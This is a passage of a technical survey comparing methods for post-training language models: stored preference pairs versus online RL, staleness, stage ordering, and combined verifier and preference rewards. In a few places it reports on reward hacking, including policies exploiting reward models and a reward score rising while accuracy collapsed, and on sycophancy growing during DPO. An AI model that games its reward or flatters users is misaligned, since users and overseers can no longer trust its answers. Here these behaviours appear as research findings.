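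MOER has the best averages, but it leads LUFFY by only 0.7 points on mathematics, and the two tied at 38.1 on a smaller model. Zhong and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and poor settings could account for some of those methods' low scores. TRAPO, which also shows the policy the start of an expert solution, collapsed early in training. Zhong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the amount of outside material, since up to four of the eight answers in a TRAPO group came from expert guidance.

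In these tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 2.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, after training with LUFFY. Another hybrid method reached 89.9%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving its choice in a format the scoring program could parse. That is less serious than losing the knowledge, but it still makes the model useless for this task.

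*Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues against copying whole expert solutions because doing so narrows the range of solutions that the policy tries. Instead, the expert helps choose a token only where the policy is uncertain. When the policy's uncertainty is half of a threshold, for example, the next token comes from an equal blend of both models' probabilities. A guided answer gets a positive advantage if it beats the average of the policy's own answers and zero advantage otherwise, so the policy is never pushed away from a guided attempt that failed. The expert must have the same vocabulary as the policy and must run during training. The method therefore loses much of the appeal of stored data, which is that old solutions can be reused without running the expert again.

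### Preference pairs as closed-ended questions

In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the stored answers into the prompt and ask the policy to score them. The policy's judgment is the rollout, and it is graded against the stored preference label. This turns a preference pair into a question with a known answer. Because the policy writes the judgment itself, ordinary GRPO applies without any correction for who wrote the stored answers.

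The reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. For two answers, the reward is 1 if the order is right, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 for a tie. If the policy ranks four answers and swaps two neighbors, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the reward is $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

Learning to judge doesn't by itself teach a model to write, so after 100 steps of training, URPO also uses the model's judgments as rewards. For each open-ended instruction, the policy writes eight answers and scores them itself. Training includes mathematics and programming problems with known solutions throughout.

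Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, where another model judges answers to open-ended instructions, and averaged 35.7% on mathematics. GRPO with a separate reward model of a similar kind scored 42.2 and 32.7%. With Qwen3-8B, however, URPO was slightly behind on mathematics, at 39.6% against 39.8%.

Lu and colleagues also report that the policy became a better judge than the dedicated reward model, scoring 85.2 against 83.6 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer. But the version with this score trained only on preferences and problems with known solutions, and it scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval, well below the untrained model's 41.6. Tang and colleagues had similarly found that policies trained on stored pairs became better at ranking answers than at writing them. Without the preference data, the RewardBench score was only 62.4, so the policy would have been a poor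 judge of its own answers.

### How much of each

Most of the evidence on mixing ratios comes from experiments that use only DPO. In an early example, *ADELIE*, a model for extracting facts from text, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that 70% offline and 30% online pairs generally worked best, with an average score of 47.7%. However, they used "online" and "offline" in an unusual way. They sampled five outputs per example from the SFT model, once, before DPO began. An "online" pair consisted of the best and worst of the five, and an "offline" pair of the reference answer and the worst. Their result is therefore about how often the chosen answer should be a reference answer, not about fresh sampling. The whole DPO stage improved the averages on fact extraction by a point or less, so the choice of ratio can't have gained much.

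*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compared pairs written by the policy with pairs from other models and found little difference between them overall. An even mix of the two did better than either alone. The mix beat other models' pairs alone by 1.5 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 0.6 to 1.4 points on benchmarks with reference answers. This supports keeping some stored pairs even when fresh ones are available, at least for open-ended tasks.

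In URPO, the exact proportions hardly mattered as long as no ingredient was missing. The researchers varied the shares of preference data, reasoning problems and open-ended instructions:

| Preferences : reasoning : instructions | AlpacaEval | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 44.8 | 35.7 |
| 1 : 2 : 1 | 42.6 | 35.1 |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 42.9 | 34.9 |
| 3 : 1 : 1 | 42.1 | 35.8 |
| 1 : 0 : 1 | 43.1 | 28.6 |
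| 1 : 1 : 0 | 31.4 | 35.0 |

Tripling the preference data lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.7 points and changed the mathematics score by 0.1. Leaving out the reasoning problems lowered the mathematics score by 7.1 points, and leaving out the instructions lowered the AlpacaEval score by 13.4.

Liu and colleagues used every closed-ended question in their source, which gave MBPO five pairs for each question, and they didn't test other ratios. The pairs have more influence than this ratio suggests. A stored pair always has a multiplier of 0.5. A group of sixteen has an average multiplier of 0.48 if the policy succeeds half the time, but only 0.16 if it succeeds 95% of the time, counting silent groups as zero. With 10,000 pairs and 2,000 questions, the pairs have 84% of the total weight at a 50% success rate and 94% at a 95% success rate. The loss as written also doesn't divide by length, so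 long stored descriptions probably have larger gradients than one-letter answers, which would give the pairs even more influence.

The mixture therefore shifts towards the stored pairs as the policy gets more questions right, even though the data set stays the same. This is undesirable if the stored answers also become less like the policy's own answers. A coefficient that keeps each part's contribution within a set range, like the one in AMIR-GRPO, would counteract the shift. So would adding harder questions during training, or letting a pair's weight fade as DPO does.

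## How fresh the samples must be, and which stage should come first

MBPO's stored pairs stay the same throughout training, while its sampled answers come from a recent version of the policy. A developer can also choose something in between by only occasionally refreshing the *generator*, the copy of the model that generates the answers. The *synchronization interval* $s$ is the number of updates between refreshes. At $s = 1$, training is online. At $s = 100$, a run of 1,000 updates uses ten versions of the generator, and an answer can be up to 99 updates old when the policy trains on it. If the generator never changes, $s$ is infinite and training is offline.

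Long intervals save time. At $s = 1$, the training machines wait for new answers and the generator waits for new weights. At $s = 100$, the generator can answer the questions for the next hundred updates in parallel, on as many machines as are free. *Iterative DPO* uses a long interval, at least one full pass through the data. It trains on a whole set of pairs, has the resulting model answer all the prompts again, builds new pairs from those answers, and repeats.

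### DPO at different intervals

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the interval for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using roughly 260,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. The generator wrote several answers to each problem, a verifier marked them, and DPO trained on one random correct answer and one random wrong one. For comparison, they ran online GRPO without the divisions by length and standard deviation. The accuracies, in percent, were:

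| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| Online GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO improved the score by 6.3 points, a little over half of online DPO's 11.3. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates achieved the full 11.3-point improvement. The order of the last four rows means little because the standard errors are over 1 point on Math500 and about 5 on AMC, and they cover only randomness in the test answers, not in training.

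The gap was larger on open-ended instructions, where a reward model picked the best and worst answers for each pair. The AlpacaEval win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO, 75.2% with GRPO, 81.6% with $s = 10$ and 83.1% with online DPO. An interval of 100 was too unstable to use here, where the training set had only 1,000 prompts and 32 updates covered all of them. The longest safe interval therefore depends on the task and the settings.

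When Lanchantin and colleagues trained online on mathematics with DPO's reference model fixed, the answers in some runs suddenly became very short and accuracy on held-out problems fell. Faster training increased this risk, and updating the reference model along with the generator reduced it. On open-ended instructions, the answers grew longer instead, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores.

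The second side effect was a sharp fall in entropy, meaning the model became nearly certain of each next token. It happened with both DPO and GRPO, at every interval except the offline one. Offline training may also have lowered entropy without the researchers detecting it, because they measured entropy on the training answers, which in offline training came from the original model. They tried rewarding entropy in the objective but couldn't keep it stable. Low entropy makes a model's answers to a question more alike, so more groups become silent.

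Unlike in offline DPO, the chosen answers did not become much less likely, and adding an SFT term to prevent this made no difference. Fresh pairs are probably the reason, because the verifier soon grades whatever answers the model starts giving in place of correct ones, as it does in GRPO.

### One harvest after a short warm-up

If a refresh every 100 updates is enough, a single refresh might be too. Verma and Ravindran (2026) tested this in *How Much Online RL is Enough?* with a method called G2D (GRPO to DPO). It first trains the model for $K$ GRPO steps as a warm-up. The warmed-up model then answers each of 1,500 training problems eight times, with more random sampling than usual. Each problem with both correct and wrong answers yields one pair, for a total of about 700. Finally, DPO trains a fresh copy of the original model on these pairs, so any improvement has to come from the pairs,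 not directly from the warm-up.

In one of the problems, a school has 110 chairs in rows of 11 and wants to keep only as many full rows as 70 students need. Seven rows hold 77 chairs, so the school should remove 33. The original model got this right in two of eight attempts. In one wrong attempt, it rounded down to six rows and answered 44. After 150 warm-up steps, it was right in four of eight. After 1,000 steps, it was right every time, so the problem no longer yielded a pair.

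The accuracies on MATH-500, in percent, and the approximate cost were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | GPU-hours | Llama-3.1-8B | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | – | 45.8 | – |
| Offline DPO ($K = 0$) | 56.2 | 2.2 | 47.1 | 2.6 |
| G2D, $K = 150$ | 62.4 | 3.8 | 46.4 | 4.5 |
| G2D, $K = 500$ | 58.5 | 10.4 | 49.4 | 11.4 |
| G2D, $K = 1000$ | 57.6 | 20.8 | 47.9 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 51.6 | 26.6 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
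| GRPO, groups of 4 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 47.5 | 54.2 |

With 150 warm-up steps, G2D beat GRPO by 10.8 points on Qwen with about a seventh of the compute. The reported hours seem inconsistent, though, because G2D with a 1,000-step warm-up reportedly took 20.8 hours, including the sampling and DPO, while 1,000 steps of GRPO alone took 26.6.

Weak GRPO runs probably explain the gap, since it would be surprising if 700 stored pairs taught a model so much more than GRPO can. To save time, Verma and Ravindran capped answers at 384 tokens during GRPO. A correct solution that runs past the cap never reaches its final answer, so the verifier marks it wrong and GRPO trains the model away from it. Of the Llama answers that lacked a final boxed result, the cap had cut off about 52% in the middle of the reasoning. The answers used for DPO could be longer, up to 512 tokens for Qwen and 896 for Llama. GRPO's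 learning rate was also only a fifth of DPO's. Small groups are a less likely cause, because doubling the group size added only about 1.5 points here, and Wu and colleagues obtained most of GRPO's usual gains with groups of two.

Both studies trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on the same 500 problems, so their results are roughly comparable. GRPO raised the score by 10.7 points for Lanchantin and colleagues and by 0.3 to 1.7 points for Verma and Ravindran. Even the best G2D score on this model, 49.4%, is below the 53.7% that Lanchantin and colleagues got from plain offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues had far more training problems and 40 GPUs, while Verma and Ravindran had one GPU, so the gap is not evidence against G2D, but it does show that Verma and Ravindran's GRPO baseline is far below what GRPO can achieve.

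Verma and Ravindran explain G2D's success by the "informativeness" of the pairs. They measure this by the share of usable problems on which the generator got three to five of eight answers right, and by an entropy that is highest when exactly half are right. Across the six warm-up lengths they tried on Qwen, they report correlations with final accuracy of 0.37 for the share and 0.25 for the entropy. Recalculating from the values they print gives 0.49 and 0.40. None of these is significant at the usual 5% level, which with six points requires a correlation above 0.81. Without the 150-step run, both correlations become negative, at −0.75 and −0.63.

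The differences in informativeness are also tiny. The share was 33.9% of 708 problems (about 240) without a warm-up and 36.3% of 691 (about 251) after 150 steps. Eleven problems can hardly account for a gain of 6.2 points. It also isn't clear why the share should matter, since DPO gives a pair the same starting weight whether the generator solved the problem once or four times in eight attempts.

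A better explanation for Llama is that the GRPO warm-up taught it the expected answer format, which made the preference labels more reliable. Before the warm-up, the verifier could not read a final answer in about 30% of Llama's attempts because the answer was cut off or badly formatted. Some of these attempts contained correct reasoning but still went into the pairs as rejected answers. A developer could probably get much of the same benefit with less compute by doing a little SFT on the format or using a more tolerant verifier.

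More random sampling raised the share of problems that yielded a pair from 23% to 47%, and replacing the hardest problems with easier ones raised it from 26% to 47%. Verma and Ravindran conclude that the number of pairs doesn't matter, but they tested this by removing only 28 of 708 pairs, too few to show much.

Both studies support a more modest conclusion than G2D's headline. Pairs that a model writes itself and a verifier labels are useful even if the model writes them only once, before training. Pairs from a later version of the model are usually better, but DPO doesn't need fresh pairs at every update. Neither study shows that stored pairs can replace well-run online training, and they did clearly worse in the better-run comparison.

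### How stale GRPO's answers can be

Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only at $s = 1$. Many implementations already use an interval of about 4, and Tian, Xie and Wei raised it to 1,024 in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026). Over 4,096 updates, the generator changes only four times at that interval, compared with 1,024 times at an interval of 4. With ordinary GRPO, the longer interval made all five models worse, by 4.0 to 9.1 points on average over five mathematics tests.

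GRPO normally uses clipping, which stops it from reinforcing a token once the token's probability has moved about 20% from its value under the model that generated the sample. After hundreds of updates, many tokens have moved that far, and much of the data no longer has any effect. When Tian and colleagues relaxed the limits to between 0 and 5 times the original probability, the model learned well at first, but then its accuracy collapsed.

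They traced the collapse to wrong answers that the policy had already learned to avoid. Suppose a token in a wrong answer had probability 0.5 when the generator wrote it, and training has since cut this to 0.00004. Its ratio is 0.00008, so GRPO hardly lowers its probability further. But the next token had probability 0.6 given the text before it, and still has 0.5. Its ratio is 0.83, so GRPO keeps lowering its probability with nearly full force, even though the policy now almost never reaches that point in the text. A full correction would multiply the two ratios and give this second token a weight of about 0.00007.

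To check this, Tian and colleagues removed different parts of these answers from training. Removing only the tokens with tiny ratios did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did. Their method, μ-GRPO, therefore drops a wrong answer altogether once any of its tokens falls below a ten-thousandth of its original probability, and keeps the relaxed limits for the rest. The average accuracies, in percent, and training times were:

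| Model | GRPO, $s = 4$ | GRPO, $s = 1024$ | μ-GRPO, $s = 1024$ | Hours, GRPO at $s = 4$ vs μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 vs 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 vs 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 vs 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 vs 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 vs 51.3 |

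μ-GRPO matched or beat ordinary GRPO's accuracy on four of the five models. The speedup averaged 1.53 times and was largest, at 2.25 times, on Qwen3-8B, the one model that lost accuracy. For every method, Tian and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on the tests themselves, which inflates all the scores somewhat and could hide a collapse late in training.

With the same number of updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, μ-GRPO scored 47.3% with eight versions of the generator, 48.0% with four, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one. Training with one version is offline, yet it scored just 1.6 points below ordinary GRPO. So most of the harm from stale answers seems to come from how the loss treats them, and refreshing the generator a few times removes most of the rest.

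This also matters for stored pairs in a GRPO loss. Because MBPO's ratios reset to 1 in every batch, a filter like the one in μ-GRPO would never detect that a rejected answer had long ago become unlikely under the policy.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, reach a similar view of stale data through prospect theory, a psychological account of risk in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They argue that training serves people best when the answers follow the probabilities people perceive, that fresh samples come close to this, and that the clipping in PPO and GRPO imitates the human bias. If so, training with a suitable loss should be able to use answers from any source.

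In practice they make two changes to an existing loss, such as DPO or GRPO. Every $k$ updates, they replace the reference model with the policy from one step earlier. They also limit each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss. (In their GRPO, the "reference model" is the model in the denominator of the ratio, which would otherwise be the generator.)

On open-ended instructions, online training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training with the same prompts and reward model. With the two changes, offline training caught up with online training for both DPO and GRPO, and for GRPO it was over six times faster. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model.

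The stored answers had to be reasonably likely under the original model. The least likely quarter of the answers, with typical token probabilities of about 0.36 to 0.70, gave significantly worse results than the rest. Pairs written by very different models, or built to contain mistakes the policy rarely makes, may well be too unlikely.

On mathematics, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on answers sampled every 64 steps, with 64 times as many answers each time. Ordinary GRPO became significantly worse, but with the two changes it reached 59.3% on MATH500, the same as online GRPO. Updating the reference model at every step made training collapse in this setting, while intervals of 12 to 24 steps worked. They didn't try fully offline training on mathematics.

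The results don't depend on the psychology, which assumes that people perceive the probabilities of tokens as they perceive those of bets. A simpler explanation for DPO is that its weight on a pair shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference model. If the reference model is updated along with the policy, the weight stays near its starting value and training keeps changing the policy. That makes DPO more like GRPO, and more like MBPO's treatment of stored pairs. These experiments are some evidence that such a loss can work on stored answers, though the collapse on mathematics shows the risk.

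### Replaying old answers

Replay is a milder use of stale data. The generator stays up to date, but the policy also retrains on some answers from earlier in the run. This is attractive for hard questions, where a correct answer may have taken many attempts to find.

*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores the correct answers to questions that the model solves some of the time, and removes a question once the model solves it in every attempt. Stored questions make up half of each training batch, and each one gets a group of one old correct answer and seven new answers. The method favors questions that the model solves about half the time, and for each question it reuses the stored answer with the lowest entropy under the current policy.

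The reason for the last choice is that a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Correct answers whose reasoning a judge model rated as sound tended to have lower entropy. Replay makes correct but badly reasoned answers more harmful than they are in ordinary GRPO, because the model may train on the same one many times. Zhan and colleagues saw models start putting useless blocks of code into mathematical solutions, and traced this to high-entropy answers in the store.

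On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replay raised the average over six mathematics tests from 45.3% to 48.3%, and the average over three general tests from 56.4% to 58.3%. It also made it possible to train a base version of Llama-3.1-8B on problems so hard that ordinary training collapsed. A replay share of one half worked best, while a share of three quarters gave worse results than no replay.

One of their own checks suggests that chance plays a large part in these differences. The method weights questions by a bell curve centered on a 50% success rate. At the standard width of 1, a question the model solves once in eight attempts has 93% of the weight of one it solves half the time. At a width of 1.5, it has 97%. Widening the curve therefore barely changes how often each question is picked, yet the mathematics average fell by about 2 points. If two nearly identical runs can differ by that much, a gain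 of 3 points on one model is weak evidence, and the gains on other models count for more. The average gains across all five models were 3.5 points on mathematics and 7.6 on general tests.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, store wrong answers as well as correct ones. They trained on 1,024 problems for three passes and added eight old answers per problem in the last pass. Their comparison of ways to choose the old answers gave these averages over seven mathematics tests, in percent:

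| Replayed answers | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 38.4 |
| Random | 30.6 | 35.4 |
| All | 23.8 | 41.5 |
| Most recent | 35.8 | 42.3 |
| Highest-scoring | 28.4 | 43.6 |
| Most varied in score | 29.4 | 36.5 |

Only the most recent answers clearly helped both models. They came from the previous pass, about 32 batches earlier, which is a short interval compared with those in μ-GRPO. Random replay made one model worse.

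Li and colleagues highlight a gain of 18.4 points for the smaller model, but this compares replay with a GRPO run that scored only 17.4%. Training without replay scored 28.2% in the comparison above. Dr. GRPO scored 30.9%, and adding replay raised that by 1.3 points. The gain on Qwen3-1.7B is more believable because it was about 4 points over both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Replay increased training time by about 15%.

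Results also depended on whether old and new answers shared a group. On Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues got 43.6% when they calculated the advantages of old and new answers separately. When they put all sixteen answers into one group, they got 27.2%, far worse than without replay. ExGRPO mixes old and new answers and still improves, but it adds only one old answer, always correct, to each group and reduces the weight of tokens that are already likely under the policy. A developer who wants to reuse stored answers in GRPO should probably add only a few to each group or keep them separate from new ones, as MBPO does.

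### Preference pairs before verified rewards

Developers of full models usually run preference training and verified training as separate stages, so they must choose an order. In 2024, *Tulu 3* set a common one, SFT then DPO then RLVR, which its successors kept. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes applying RLVR to the best models from the DPO stage. After the first round of RLVR, the 13-billion-parameter model was worse at mathematics than an earlier development version, so the developers added two more rounds, one on grade-school problems and one on competition problems. Because RLVR came last, they could repair this weakness without repeating DPO.

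*Olmo 3* (2025) directly supports this order, reporting that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. Scores also rose at each of the three stages, so the model that went through DPO started reinforcement learning with a higher score and gained more from it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions in SFT, about 200,000 pairs in DPO, and about 105,000 prompts in the final stage, which used verified rewards and no KL penalty. Six models in the same family go from pre-training directly to reinforcement learning, so neither SFT nor DPO is strictly necessary.

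DPO may help the stage after it by raising success rates on hard questions, so that fewer groups contain only wrong answers. It can also make a model finish its answers in a form that the verifier can parse. The warm-up in G2D did this for Llama, though with the stages in the opposite order.

*InternVL3.5* (2025), the report on a family of vision-language models, has the fullest argument for putting stored pairs first. Its "Cascade RL" starts with mixed preference optimization, the same extended DPO loss as in Skywork R1V2, on about 200,000 pairs. GSPO follows, on about 70,000 questions with verified answers. The developers give three reasons:

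- The first stage is cheap, because models of different sizes can share the same stored answers.
- Stronger models train more stably online, so the first stage makes the second less sensitive to its settings.
- After the first stage, the model needs fewer online steps to reach a higher score.

The developers also saved work by reusing the stored answers to choose questions for the online stage, keeping those with a success rate between 20% and 80%. If those rates held for the model being trained, at most 17% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong and so give no training signal. But the rates come from answers shared across the model family, so they are only a rough guide for a much stronger or weaker model.

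They add, correctly, that stored answers reduce reward hacking, because the model can't search for new ways to exploit the reward while the answers stay fixed. But if the stored pairs already favor something undesirable, the model will learn it, and a later verified stage may not remove it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through RLVR. A verifier that checks mathematics doesn't penalize sycophancy, so RLVR leaves it in place. Training only on pairs chosen with GPT-4.1 as a judge led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs from a fixed heuristic.

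### Verified rewards before preferences

Some recent recipes move the preference stage or replace it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a September report on post-training an open base model, trains on verified rewards first and on rewards from judge models or reward models later. It puts more reliable rewards earlier so that the model spends less time training on rewards it could learn to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* had limited its reward models to the last 400 steps for a similar reason. Rufus-Air beat the official model built on the same base on every reported test except one for creative writing. This result compares two whole recipes, so it doesn't show that the order was responsible.

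*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) takes the opposite position and uses no stored pairs. After SFT, its developers train the model online on human preferences, then on instruction following, mathematics, programming, and software engineering, in that order. They put preferences first because this made the answers less wordy and repetitive. A model that repeats itself can hit the token limit before it gives a final answer, and the verifier then marks sound reasoning as wrong. The 384-token cap in G2D caused an extreme form of this problem.

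The argument in Rufus-Air applies to reward models that score new answers, because the policy can search for their weaknesses. Stored pairs don't allow such a search, so using pairs first, verified rewards second, and a reward model briefly at the end is consistent with that argument. Of these recipes, only Nemotron-Cascade, which exposes the model to a learned reward early, conflicts with it. The verified stages that follow may undo some of the damage, but only where a verifier can detect it.

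The last stage also has an advantage because no later training weakens its effects. Lanchantin and colleagues saw accuracy on mathematics fall sharply when training on open-ended instructions came second. A developer who cares most about correct answers therefore has a reason to train with the verifier last, or at least to keep some verifiable questions in the final stage.

Few experiments compare the two orders directly. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models with DPO and GRPO in both orders after SFT, and with each of those two alone. These comparisons are needed because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so a single sequence can't separate what a stage adds from what it inherits. But the study measures whose values a model agrees with, and the better order for correct answers could be different.

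## When correctness and preference judge the same answer

MBPO uses preference labels on some prompts and a verifier on others, so no answer gets both kinds of feedback. A developer can instead score every sampled answer twice, once for correctness and once for quality. The two scores sometimes favor different answers, and the training rule then determines whether the model learns from the correct answer or the one that reads better.

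### Four answers with two scores each

Suppose a model answers a word problem four times. A verifier checks the final number, and a reward model scores the explanation from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Verifier | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| A: right and clearly explained | 1 | 0.8 |
| B: right but terse and hard to follow | 1 | 0.2 |
| C: wrong because of one slip, otherwise beautifully explained | 0 | 0.9 |
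| D: wrong and muddled | 0 | 0.3 |

Answers like C are common. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested a mathematics reward model on groups containing both right and wrong answers. On average, it scored the wrong answer above the right one in about a fifth of the pairs, and in 14% of the groups it did little better than chance.

Different rules give these four answers the following advantages:

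| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weighted sum, 80% correctness | +1.14 | +0.84 | −0.84 | −1.14 |
| Weighted sum, 50% correctness | +1.39 | +0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |
| Weighted sum, 20% correctness | +1.21 | −0.73 | +0.73 | −1.21 |
| Separately normalized rewards (GDPO) | +1.82 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −1.82 |
| Preference rank only (GOPO) | +0.67 | −2 | +2 | −0.67 |
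| Correctness first, then preference (G3PO) | +2 | +0.67 | −0.67 | −2 |

With the verifier alone, C never gets a higher advantage than B. But A and B get the same advantage, so the model gets no extra reward for explaining its answers clearly.

### Adding the scores

The weighted sum gives each answer the reward $\alpha r^v + (1-\alpha) r^p$, where $r^v$ is the verifier's score and $r^p$ is the preference score. The wrong answer C has a preference score 0.7 higher than the correct answer B, so C gets the higher reward when $\alpha$ is below 0.41. If preference scores lie between 0 and 1, an $\alpha$ above 0.5 keeps every correct answer above every wrong one in any group. With a lower $\alpha$, B can get a negative advantage, and training then makes a correct answer less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen when other rewards are added to the sum.

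The weight $\alpha$ matters only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If all four answers are wrong, they get the same verifier score, so they differ only in preference score. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight, so the updates are the same whether $\alpha$ is 0.2 or 0.8. On hard questions, preference therefore drives most of the updates. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates that, when no answer can earn both the main reward and an auxiliary one, such updates can lead the policy to settle on answers that earn only the auxiliary reward. This can happen even if the main reward has the larger weight, unless the auxiliary weight stays below a threshold.

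*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix a different weakness of summed rewards. If one of two answers earns no reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) standardizes each reward within the group before adding them, so the other answer gets twice the advantage if it earns both rewards. It then rescales the results over the whole batch, which doesn't change their order. On a tool-use benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO.

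Standardizing also discards the size of the preference differences. If the four preference scores were 0.58, 0.52, 0.59 and 0.53, GDPO would give the same advantages as in the table, with C above B. A difference of 0.07 may be noise in the reward model, but GDPO gives it the same weight as a difference of 0.7.

Simply giving correctness more weight in GDPO may not work well. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried something similar with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, because writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one. A *gate*, which gave the length reward only to correct answers, worked better. Under GDPO, the gate raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit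 rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Both results were still better than those of the untrained model, which scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time.

In the four-answer example, a gate would set the preference scores of C and D to zero, so neither could outscore B as long as correctness had a positive weight. The gate would also provide no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Training then wouldn't reinforce polished mistakes, but the model also couldn't learn from the difference between a nearly correct answer and nonsense.

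A gate is less reliable when correctness has degrees, such as the share of tests a program passes. If two programs both pass the gate, the less correct one can still score higher overall because of its auxiliary reward. *CONCUR* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the auxiliary scores within each group so that, of any two answers, the one with the higher main reward ranks higher.

### Ranking the answers

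Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) drop reward magnitudes in *GOPO* (group ordinal policy optimization) and use only the ranking of answers. They argue that a reward model learns from pairs which of two answers is better, so the order of its scores is more trustworthy than the distance between them. GOPO gives the best answer in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them.

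On summarization and chat, where no verifier was available, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's answers to GRPO's in most comparisons, with win rates up to 62%. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. Some of this speed may come from larger updates, since Choi and colleagues calculate that ranks produce larger gradients than GRPO's usual advantages, especially in small groups. GOPO is a poor choice by itself for questions with definite answers because it ignores correctness, and in the example it gives the polished mistake the highest advantage.

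Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, combine this ranking with a verifier. G3PO (group verifiability-prioritised preference policy optimisation) sorts the answers by correctness and uses preference only to order answers with the same verdict. This is called a lexicographic order, because a dictionary likewise looks at the second letter of two words only when the first letters match. The advantage is

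$$A_i = 2 - (\bar\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1},$$

where $\bar\rho_i$ is the answer's rank and $G$ the size of the group. Answers that tie on both scores share the average of their ranks. The preference score comes from a *process reward model* (PRM), which judges the steps of a solution as well as its result.

G3PO always gives a correct answer a higher advantage than a wrong one, but it doesn't guarantee that wrong answers get negative advantages. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets +2, and the three best wrong answers get +1.43, +0.86 and +0.29, so training makes them more likely too. With the verifier alone, all seven wrong answers would get −0.38. If seven of the eight answers are correct, G3PO gives three of the correct ones a negative advantage. Pronesti and colleagues don't discuss this. Rewarding wrong answers may help on hard questions if the best ones are nearly right, but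 it relies heavily on the PRM to recognize them.

An earlier method, HERO, avoids the problem by keeping preference differences small. Tao and colleagues rescale the reward model's scores to between 0.95 and 1.05 for correct answers and between −0.05 and 0.05 for wrong ones, then apply GRPO. The four answers in the example get advantages of +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. With these ranges, every wrong answer in a group of eight gets a negative advantage if the group also contains a right answer. When all the answers in a group are wrong, GRPO still reinforces the ones that the reward model scores highest.

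Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that a program can check. HERO averaged 62.0% on four mathematics tests, compared with 58.3% for the verifier alone, 56.4% for the reward model alone and 58.7% for the best of three weighted sums. Ordering the wrong answers helped more than ordering the correct ones. When the reward model was used alone on problems that are hard to check, the average score it gave rose from under 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to below 20%.

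HERO multiplies all rewards for a question by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Tao and colleagues credit this weight with 1.2 of the points above, but as the formula is written, it should have no effect, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels it. Either their code differs from the formula or differences of this size can arise by chance.

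The order can include other criteria. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) sorts answers by correctness, then puts shorter correct answers ahead of longer ones, and uses the reward model only to order correct answers of similar length. This counteracts the reward model's bias toward long answers.

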